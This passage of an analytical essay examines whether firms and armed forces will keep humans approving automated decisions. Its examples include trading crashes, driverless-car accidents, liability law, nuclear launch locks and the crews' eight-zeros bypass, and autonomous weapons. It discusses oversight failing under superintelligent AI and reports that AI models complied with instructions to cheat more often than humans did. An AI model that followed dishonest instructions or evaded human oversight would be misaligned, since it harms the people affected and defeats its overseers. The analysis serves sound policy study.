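(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both start at 1. Raising C to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. On this estimate, people are such a tight bottleneck that better AI helps little until it takes over some of their part of the work or makes it quicker.

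But besides approving work, people also have to test a product, polish it and work out what customers want. More new apps have appeared since 2025, but total use of new apps hasn't risen, and a company can't fix that by approving code faster. Demirer and colleagues also infer the bottleneck from the pattern of results and don't observe reviewers directly. The study by He and colleagues does observe them, and it shows a company reducing human review within months once it became the slow step. Together, the studies suggest that firms will quickly drop approval of routine work, but will gain less from this than the number of changes suggests.

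### Decisions that can wait

For the largest decisions, getting a person's approval usually takes far less time than the other steps. The US Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy the games company Activision Blizzard, and completed the purchase 21 months later, after regulators in several countries had examined it. Another week for the board to read the proposal would have added about 1% to that time. Product strategy is similar, since a carmaker needs years to design a new model and prepare a factory for it.

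Nuclear weapons are a hard case because a leader may have very little time to decide whether to use them. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and once officers have detected and confirmed the attack, the president may have ten minutes or less. A person can make the decision in that time, but only under very bad conditions. Governments can relieve this pressure without automating anything. A country whose missile submarines would survive the attack can retaliate the next day, so its leader, unlike a ship's captain under attack, doesn't have to decide before the first missiles land.

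When soldiers and ministers complain that war has become too fast, they sometimes mean something other than the time it takes a person to approve a strike. In September 2026, when Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that the military's procedures were not keeping up with how quickly war was changing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An armed force can buy drones in a month instead of five years and still have an officer approve each strike.

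AI could make human approval a larger share of the time a decision takes by speeding up the other steps. If a staff takes 30 days to draft a campaign plan and a general takes one day to review it, his review is about 3% of the total time. If AI drafts the plan in an hour, his review is 96%. He will look like the bottleneck, and officers under him will say so. But the plan is still ready almost 30 days sooner than before. Faster planning doesn't make ships cross an ocean any faster, and cutting the day of review helps only if the enemy could have used that day.

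### When the reviewer can't judge

Requiring human approval is the greatest disadvantage when many decisions arrive within seconds and an adversary gains from any delay, as in missile defence, or when the enemy can cut the person off, as by jamming a drone's signal. The disadvantage is also large in high-speed trading, despite that industry's expensive failures. It is smaller in routine, high-volume work such as code, where approval creates a queue that a company can shorten by hiring reviewers or checking only the riskiest items. It is smallest in decisions about wars, mergers and product strategy. On present evidence, competition gives nobody a good reason to remove people from those decisions to save time.

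Superintelligent AI would add a different problem, because reviewers might have to choose, as Yudkowsky describes, between trusting a plan they can't follow and losing the benefit of the system. Directors could hire experts to check the system's argument for a merger, but the experts might take a year and still fail to verify it.

A mild form of approval on trust may already be happening at the software company. Both before and after the AI mandate, a person approved about half of its changes without writing a comment. Some of those reviewers surely read the code carefully and had nothing to add, but we can't tell which ones from the records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* similarly treats review rates as a proxy for human attention, and a person can pay attention to code without understanding it.

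The disadvantage of keeping a person in the decision depends on how easily people can check the work. A program can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however clever its author is. An air-defence crew can see whether its missile hit. There is no such test for a merger or a war plan, and by the time the results are clear it is usually too late to change the decision. Superintelligent AI would therefore weaken human approval most in the decisions where approval now adds the least delay. A board could keep voting on every merger without falling behind its competitors and still be unable to tell a good proposal from a disastrous one.

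## Who pays when an autonomous system fails

A board that can't tell a good proposal from a disastrous one still has a reason to hesitate, because a disaster could ruin the company. The start-up founder who argued with Kaj Sotala in 2016 relied on this reason. But this gives the board reason to avoid only the losses that directors and shareholders would bear, which can be a small part of the harm.

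### The loss rule

Suppose a system would earn its owner a benefit B, has a chance p of failing badly, and would cost the owner L if it failed. An owner who cares only about its own money deploys the system if

B > p × L

L leaves out the externalised loss, which is the part of the harm that falls on people other than those who chose to deploy.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion expects to earn $50 million from an autonomous system with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. It deploys the system because it comes out $30 million ahead on average. Society's expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the $50 million the company expects to earn.

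Limited liability caps the company's losses. If a company can't pay for the harm it causes, the victims can take what the company owns but not the shareholders' houses. Without this protection, few people would buy shares in a railway. But it also means that a $200 billion disaster deters the company no more than a $2 billion one, and that small companies have the least reason to be careful. For the same $50 million, the company in the example would accept any chance of failure below 2.5%. A start-up worth $200 million would accept up to 25%, while a company worth $20 billion, which could pay for all the harm, would accept only up to 0.25%.

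The example also leaves out what customers gain. If the system saved them $160 million more than they paid for it, deploying it would be worthwhile for society too. Some companies may therefore be too cautious, though there's no reason to expect customers' savings to be largest where the possible disaster is largest.

The rule can't deter anyone from risking a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. The owner would die too, but that is a weak deterrent. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of the $2 billion company and would want $1 million to accept a 1% chance of dying. Her share of the benefit is $5 million and her share of the expected loss is $2 million, so she is $2 million ahead after allowing for the risk to her life. If everyone else wanted the same compensation, the company would owe 8 billion people $1 million each. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues,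 the winner takes some precautions because a disaster would hurt it too. The founder has the same reason for caution, but she takes into account only her own life out of the 8 billion at risk.

### The crash of May 2010

Trading firms have let software risk their own money for decades, so their history is the best record of how people respond when autonomous systems fail.

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts (about $4.1 billion) on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The US futures and securities regulators reconstructed what happened next in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises. The fund had once made a sale at least this large over five hours, partly by hand. This time it used an algorithm that aimed to keep its sales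 at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm used trading volume as a measure of demand, so it sold faster while real buyers were disappearing. The price fell about 5% in four and a half minutes. Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The algorithm went on selling for another six minutes.

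In a separate crisis in ordinary shares, some firms' trading systems shut themselves down, leaving so few traders that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels. An investor who had sold a $100 share for $35 got it back, but one who had sold for $45 did not. People who had never used the algorithm therefore paid for some of its effects.

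The fund's algorithm followed its instructions, and regulators blamed the crash on an order placed without regard to price in a volatile market. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) instead attributes the crash to an error in trading software. US prosecutors later charged a British trader and said that his fake orders had contributed. A system that follows its instructions can still do a great deal of damage if they leave out something that a human trader would have noticed.

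### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is a harder case for the founder, because Knight paid for most of it. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong inside the firm.

Knight's router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had bought and stop when it had enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

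When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received that signal and started sending orders with no way to detect when to stop. It was supposed to fill 212 customer orders but made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million it had first announced.

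Knight Capital's trading loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Investors rescued the firm within days, but its shareholders lost most of their money, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC's $12 million fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave Knight a far stronger reason to be careful than the fine did.

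Knight also had warnings before the disaster. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems quoted prices from test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could fail in different ways. On the morning of the disaster, before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router.

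Knight's managers were presumably as frightened of losing $460 million as the founder's investors would have been. But the loss rule depends on how likely people think failure is, and the managers didn't know their router could fail this way. Bearing the loss gave them a reason to look for the fault, but they didn't find it.

### Who made trading firms add controls

The trading industry kept the automation and added switches that stop everything and software that blocks bad orders, rather than going back to having people approve each trade.

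Regulators had already required some of this before Knight failed. The SEC announced the market access rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name (SEC, 2010). Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared this to lending a car to a friend who has no licence. The rule made brokers check orders automatically before they reached the market and block any that exceeded preset limits on credit or capital. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive was supposed to certify that the firm complied, but certified only that it had "processes" for complying. The penalty against Knight was the first under the rule, according to SEC (2013).

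After Knight's failure, exchanges, brokers and investors wrote to the SEC in September 2012 to recommend kill switches, as Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reports. An exchange would use a kill switch to cut off a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold. Executives from Citadel and GETCO, two large trading firms, supported the idea at an SEC meeting the next month. An executive from TD Ameritrade, a broker, preferred switches that people operate, because an automatic switch could malfunction too.

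Understandably, the firms wanted this at the exchange, where no firm would fall behind its competitors by accepting it. The European Parliament considered making every trader wait half a second before a trade. The EU's final law left out this delay but required kill switches. Article 12 of the EU's rules, also found in UK law as *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that this is because an algorithm may not behave as expected.

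Ten years after Knight, Citigroup still had gaps in its controls. According to the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022, but a typing error created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The order had set off 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains that the trader could dismiss most of the alerts without reading them all. Only 65 were blocks that the trader couldn't override, and none of these limited an order's total value. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total.

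The person was the weakest control in this case, while the automatic block stopped more than half of the order. A firm that learned from this would probably add more automatic blocks and might trust its staff's approval less. Supervision of these controls is still uneven. ESMA (2026) issued guidance in February because national supervisors differed on matters such as pre-trade checks, and included a part on AI because trading firms now use more of it.

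Firms wrote some controls to protect themselves. Even Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group. Regulators then required controls more generally, often after a failure showed which ones were missing. This approach is reassuring for failures a market can survive, but it's a poor one for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

### The driver, the operator and the licence

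Driverless cars mostly injure people outside the company, so they are a test of what happens when the firm doesn't bear most of the harm itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

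A safety operator was at the wheel, watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Uber settled with the family and stopped testing for nine months. The founder had expected Uber to leave its drivers responsible for accidents, and the criminal blame did fall on the employee who was supposed to be watching the road.

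Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had no driver to blame when one of its cars failed. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits and said it had not shown officials footage of the dragging. Cruise then withdrew all its driverless cars nationwide.

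Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the woman at between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Compensation was a tiny part of what the accident cost. The permits mattered far more, because a regulator that can close a business can make its owner lose much more than the damages. A regulator can do this only if the company needs permission to operate and the regulator finds out what happened.

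Waymo has since expanded, and in February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has mostly sold cars that steer themselves but require the owner to keep watching, though it began offering some rides without a safety monitor in Austin in January 2026. When a supervised Tesla crashes, the company can argue that the driver should have intervened. But in August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, which Tesla contested.

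Putting a person in or on the loop can therefore pass on the loss. A company that expects its system to fail occasionally may prefer to keep someone in the driver's seat to take responsibility, even if that person rarely prevents a crash. Waymo can't pass on the loss this way, and it removed more human control than the companies that could.

### Insurers and courts

Insurance could bring the loss rule closer to society's interests. A company that had to insure the full $20 billion of harm in the example would pay a premium of at least $200 million, so it wouldn't deploy the system for a benefit of $50 million. US law has a similar requirement for nuclear reactors, whose owners must buy insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion. Nobody has imposed a comparable duty on companies that build or use advanced AI.

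Insurers have instead begun to withdraw coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes the standard wording for many US business policies, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. The founder had predicted that insurers would refuse to pay when managers removed themselves from a decision. But an exclusion this broad can apply to AI advice as well as AI action, so a company might be no better insured if it keeps a manager in charge.

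Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian firm Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for chatbots that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, audits AI agents against its own standard before it insures them. Such an audit could give companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. AI policies like these typically pay up to tens of millions of dollars, which would cover a ruined contract but not the disaster in the example.

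Courts have given companies little room to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected what it described as the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Most US states have had laws for over 20 years that can bind a company to a contract its software made, even if no employee looked at it. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence of a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

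Legislators elsewhere are moving the same way. New EU rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, treat software as a product, so the victim of a defective AI system need not prove that its maker was careless. Britain passed a law in 2024 that will make companies, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. These laws put more of the loss on the firms that choose to deploy autonomous systems, but they do not help victims recover losses beyond what the firm and its insurer can pay.

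Armed forces face much less of this. US law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not for harm from combat in wartime. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also gives strong protection to companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. If an autonomous drone hits the wrong house, the family inside will usually have nobody to sue. A commander on a ship under attack could die from the machine's mistake, as the founder warned, but the person who approves a drone programme is normally far from its targets and will worry most about friendly fire, a lost battle or a scandal. An intelligence agency may not even have to worry about a scandal, because outsiders may never learn that its system failed.

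### Delegating the dishonest part

An executive or official can also want an autonomous system because it protects him from blame. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested a similar idea. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

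In the first experiment, 597 people were randomly assigned either to report die rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. Some of those instructing a machine wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. Others chose the examples from which the machine would learn. The rest set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, without having to specify what the machine should report.

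About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. This fell to about 75% when they delegated to a machine using explicit rules, and to between 12 and 16% when they only set it a goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports the same pattern whether people had to delegate or chose to. The whole project included 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, according to Euro Security's *Deception and fraud* (2025).

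Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human agents who received instructions in ordinary language. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, about 25 to 40% of the human agents complied, compared with about 60 to 95% of the AI models. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

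These results suggest that managers might want autonomy for deniability, not only for speed. A manager who approves every step has to see how his AI agent meets its targets. If he tells it only to cut costs by 10%, he can benefit from the savings and later say he never asked for anything improper. He could also do this with a human employee, but the employee might refuse to do anything improper, or might report him.

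However, the participants were playing for cents, and nobody could sue or dismiss them. The experiments measured dishonesty and didn't test whether delegation reduced blame. In California, a company can no longer use its system's autonomy as an excuse, although a manager may still be able to do so inside the company.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which group members decide how much money to give to a common fund, and everyone risks losing the rest of their money if the fund falls short. People who delegated these choices to an artificial agent acted more in the group's interest. They would share any loss caused by selfishness, whereas the people who cheated at dice lost nothing. This difference is what the loss rule would predict, but the comparison is only suggestive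 because the games differ in other ways too.

### When accountable people hold back

Trading firms feared a loss like Knight's enough to ask for kill switches. But like Waymo, they made their automation safer instead of limiting it to giving advice. Fear of loss is therefore better evidence for the prediction that firms will want agents under their command than for the founder's prediction.

Accountability restrains a company best when the possible loss is large enough to hurt it, small enough for it to pay, and easy to foresee. The owner of a superintelligent system might not understand how it could go wrong, and might have far too little money to pay for the harm it caused. The owner would then have the weakest financial reason to hold back when the possible harm to others is greatest.

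## How armed forces have treated control over dangerous machines

Nuclear weapons can do far more harm than any owner could pay for. Armed forces have kept them for eight decades, mostly in secret and with little legal risk, so their record shows how much they care about control when they have no financial reason to. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, argues that they care a great deal, because a weapon that might not do what its commander wants is a bad weapon. If he is right, armed forces should be very reluctant to buy a superintelligent system they can't predict.

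### Always and never

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) describes an "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might hope to win by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or without a proper order. Measures that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. For example, if commanders have permission in advance to fire, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer is more likely to start a war.

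The claim that armed forces want predictable weapons can mean two things. An officer whose job is to retaliate worries most about a missile that doesn't fire, while a president may worry more about one that fires without his order. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes a further demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more closely than other weapons, and says this can make it harder to prevent both failures.

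In the 1950s the United States usually put being able to use its nuclear weapons ahead of preventing their unauthorized use. *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014), by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes how President Eisenhower reluctantly let about half a dozen senior commanders use nuclear weapons without his approval if they were under attack and had no time to reach him. He worried that someone might do "something foolish down the chain of command", and kept the arrangement secret. When President Kennedy took office, his advisers told him that a subordinate could start a nuclear war without orders. They recommended ending the practice, but Kennedy neither renewed Eisenhower's permissions nor revoked them.

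Eisenhower gave up some control for much the same reason that armies let drones attack without their pilots. He wanted to make the decision himself but thought being unable to respond would be worse.

### The fight over locks

In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found that the United States had almost no control over its nuclear weapons there. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, saw German pilots sitting in German planes carrying American atomic bombs, with one American sentry with a rifle to stop them from taking off. Agnew promoted the idea of a coded lock inside each weapon, so that someone who had the weapon could not use it without the code.

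The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. A State Department memo from 1961 summarised their view as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program". They feared that locks meant to make the weapons safer would make them less reliable. The engineers changed the name of the locks from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping the military would find this less offensive.

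In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options, and he chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner thought the locks would protect well against a single deranged person and would deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis. They could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized. He answered the worry about reliability by saying that the equipment was simple and that, in an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to use it as before.

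Officers who opposed coded locks on nuclear missiles had a reasonable argument, because a single failure could disable the whole force. If locks jam on 1% of 1,000 missiles, the force loses about ten, which hardly affects its ability to retaliate. But if the enemy destroys the headquarters that sends the unlock code, all 1,000 may stay in their silos. An Air Force general warned that saboteurs might use the locks to disable every Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. A commander could similarly object to an off switch on a fleet of AI-controlled weapons, because an enemy who learned to use it could stop the whole fleet.

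Kennedy's order covered only NATO's weapons, and the Air Force and Navy spent years blocking locks on the weapons they alone controlled. They preferred discipline, psychological screening, and a rule that two people must be present. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks, and it took two more years to fit the rest.

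The armed forces came to see an advantage in the locks. With locks fitted, they could move weapons out of depots in a crisis, where an enemy might destroy them all at once, without giving every unit the power to use them. Better control made officers more willing to spread the weapons out, much as Stafford, Dafoe and Trager's model would suggest.

### The eight zeros

According to Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, the Air Force made the locks on its missiles useless for years by setting the code to 00000000 and telling it to every crew. The Air Force denied this to Congress, saying that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

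Blair answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition instructed crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions", and their launch checklist had them turn a switch to unlock the missiles but had no step for entering a different code. This evidence is incomplete, because the manual gives the setting only for normal conditions and Blair relies partly on his own memory for what happened in a launch. But he also quotes an official history from 1977, in which Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes removing the unlocking code from the launch centres. Until that removal, the crews had the code beside them, whatever its digits were, so the lock could delay an intruder who didn't know the code but could not stop the crew.

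The Air Force changed this to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other. To compensate, the command installed panels that worked only with a code sent from outside in the launch order. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, the codes now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

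Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had wanted the locks, was furious when Blair told him many years later that the crews had known the combination. Feaver calls this problem the "paradox of control". The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find a way around the restriction. The leaders may not know when this has happened, so a president could order a safeguard and see it installed without getting the control he thought he had.

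### The Soviet system that kept a few people

The Soviet Union completed a system called Perimeter in 1985 because its leaders feared that an American attack might kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine Still Activated*, if the system was switched on, detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Perimeter therefore bypassed nearly everyone in the chain of command but left the final decision to a person.

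Some Soviet commanders wanted to remove that person too. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of a book by the journalist David Hoffman, they worried that operators might have pangs of conscience, so they pushed for a design run by computers. This is one of the few cases in which officers apparently wanted a machine because it wouldn't refuse. According to an account in Daily Kos (2009), the Soviets drew up plans for a fully automatic version but dropped it because they thought it too risky to leave such a decision to computers.

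It is hard to know how far to trust accounts of Soviet nuclear planning, because much of what outsiders know comes from interviews with former officials. National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1995 study based on such interviews. Former officers have good reason to remember their own side as too sensible to build a doomsday machine. Podvig (2025) describes the Soviet record of nuclear accidents as fragmentary, with almost no documents, so historians have to use memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Writers on Perimeter disagree about whether engineers ever connected it to sensors that could detect an attack.

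If the account is right, it is strong evidence of reluctance to remove people from launch decisions. The Soviets badly needed a weapon that always worked and did not have to reassure a public or fear the courts, yet they still kept people in the final step. Feaver believes that American leaders shared this reluctance. He told the Senate that the United States had been able for decades to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, but that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that this would be extremely foolhardy.

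Perimeter may also have given people more time. Gizmodo quotes the view that it was meant to calm Soviet hotheads, who could wait for better information if they knew that retaliation was certain. In a 2009 KPBS radio interview, the journalist Nicholas Thompson said the system still existed but, as far as he understood, was not on high alert. A former commander of Russia's missile forces later said it was working and had been improved, according to The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"*.

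### Promises about nuclear use

Governments have since made this reluctance public. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar promises. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Congress included a similar principle in its defence law for 2025.

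Neither president gave up much in the Lima statement, since neither was known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. The statement isn't a treaty, has no inspections, and didn't commit Russia to anything. In 2026 it therefore depends on two governments keeping their word, and one of them has changed presidents since the statement was made. The wider system of agreements has also weakened. Fujimoto and Benz report that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

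They also describe a Pentagon strategy to connect nuclear command and communications to a wider military network in which AI helps to interpret information. A government could do this and still keep its promise about the final decision. But the person who decides depends on what the warning system reports and which options the planners have prepared. General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, thought that the planners of his time had abused that dependence. In a passage quoted by Blair (2014), he describes a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Official policy was that the country could absorb a first strike before responding, but by Butler's account the planners had made it very hard for the president to choose that option, even though the final decision was still his.

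### A correct machine and a faulty one

Air-defence crews make decisions about automated weapons far more often than presidents do about nuclear weapons, and the crews' worst mistakes are better documented. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. About seven minutes later the cruiser's crew shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

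The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain approved the shot. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. The displays made this mistake easier to make, because the large screens didn't show altitude. Somebody had to read it off a smaller screen and work out whether the aircraft was rising or falling.

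A person was in the loop and made the decision worse, though nobody can say what the ship would have done on an automatic setting, since that depends on the rules the captain had chosen. The investigators recommended better displays. The Navy kept Aegis and its automatic modes, and later funded years of research into how crews make decisions under stress.

The US Army had the opposite problem with its Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had very little time, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit detected what looked like an incoming missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon weapons policy, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was set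 to fire automatically. It fired, killing the pilot of a US Navy jet.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. The panel also compared the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged in the war with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,500 flights per missile. A system that mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile will make about two such mistakes in 41,000 flights, and the Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. By the rule used earlier for purchase orders, the Army would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 20,000, far more than any peacetime exercise provides.

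The panel wanted operators to have more control and better ways to identify friendly aircraft. The Army asked John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of his career, to investigate what had gone wrong. He blamed uncritical trust in the automation, and in 2017 he was still warning that crews needed much deeper training than they usually got. Soldiers who supervise a machine that is almost always right get very little practice at noticing its errors.

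Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) contrasts the Patriot crews with the Aegis crews he later visited. The sailors saw the automatic settings as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, tested them thoroughly, and practised using a physical key that stops the system from firing. He thinks this culture matters at least as much as the machine. Both services wanted control, but by his account the Navy worked much harder for it after its disaster. Neither service gave up the automation after its disaster.

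### Weapons that officers didn't want to fire

Armed forces have sometimes abandoned weapons that could choose their own targets. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and search for enemy ships. It never used one in combat and withdrew the missile in the early 1990s. According to Scharre, officers didn't want to waste an expensive missile on a patch of sea that the target might have left, or where the missile might find a different ship. The missile took about half an hour to fly 450 km, during which a ship doing 30 knots could move nearly 30 km.

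Two other American projects never entered service. Tacit Rainbow, which would have circled until it detected an enemy radar, ended in 1991 after technical trouble and rising costs. LOCAAS, a small flying munition designed to find and attack vehicles by itself, reached test flights in the following decade. Unease about a weapon that could attack without human approval may have contributed to its end, but it also had to compete for money with weapons that commanders already knew how to use. Other armed forces went ahead with similar weapons. Israel built the Harpy, which hunts for radars much as Tacit Rainbow would have, and sold it to several countries.

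Britain's Brimstone missile is a clearer case of officers choosing control. It was designed to search an area for armoured vehicles on its own after a pilot fired it, which suited a war against columns of Soviet tanks. In Afghanistan, targets were close to civilians, and the rules of engagement required a person to pick out each one. In 2008 the Royal Air Force therefore bought a version that can also follow a laser that a person points at the target. It kept the old mode for a different kind of war.

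Armed forces can be cautious even about armed robots that don't fire autonomously. In 2007 the US Army sent three remotely controlled armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq, but soldiers never fired them in combat. An Army official explained the following year that a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to, apparently during earlier testing, and that one bad accident could set the field back by a decade or two.

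Professional culture is the hardest cause to separate from the others. In 2013 the Navy landed an experimental jet drone, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier, and many people expected a combat drone to follow. In 2016 the Navy decided to build a refueling drone instead. Scharre suspects that pilots were protecting their own jobs. The Navy could answer that its fighters badly needed more range. A service run by pilots would like that answer even if it were true, and under either explanation the decision is weak evidence of whether anyone thought the drone was dangerous.

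These cases give Horowitz's argument some support, because officers do avoid weapons that they don't expect to do what they want. But they mostly asked whether a weapon would hit the right target often enough to be worth its price, and a more capable weapon would change the answer. Much of the reluctance about the Tomahawk would have disappeared if it had been able to tell a Soviet destroyer from a freighter and guess where the destroyer had gone.

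### What officers want when somebody asks

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider conducted one of the few surveys of soldiers on this subject, questioning several hundred American troops whose job was to call in air strikes. When friendly soldiers were under fire, most preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to a drone, even though a human would have flown the drone remotely. They trusted a pilot who shared some of their danger and could see what was happening. Most of those surveyed had experience of real strikes, so their answers deserve more weight than those of people who have only read about such weapons.

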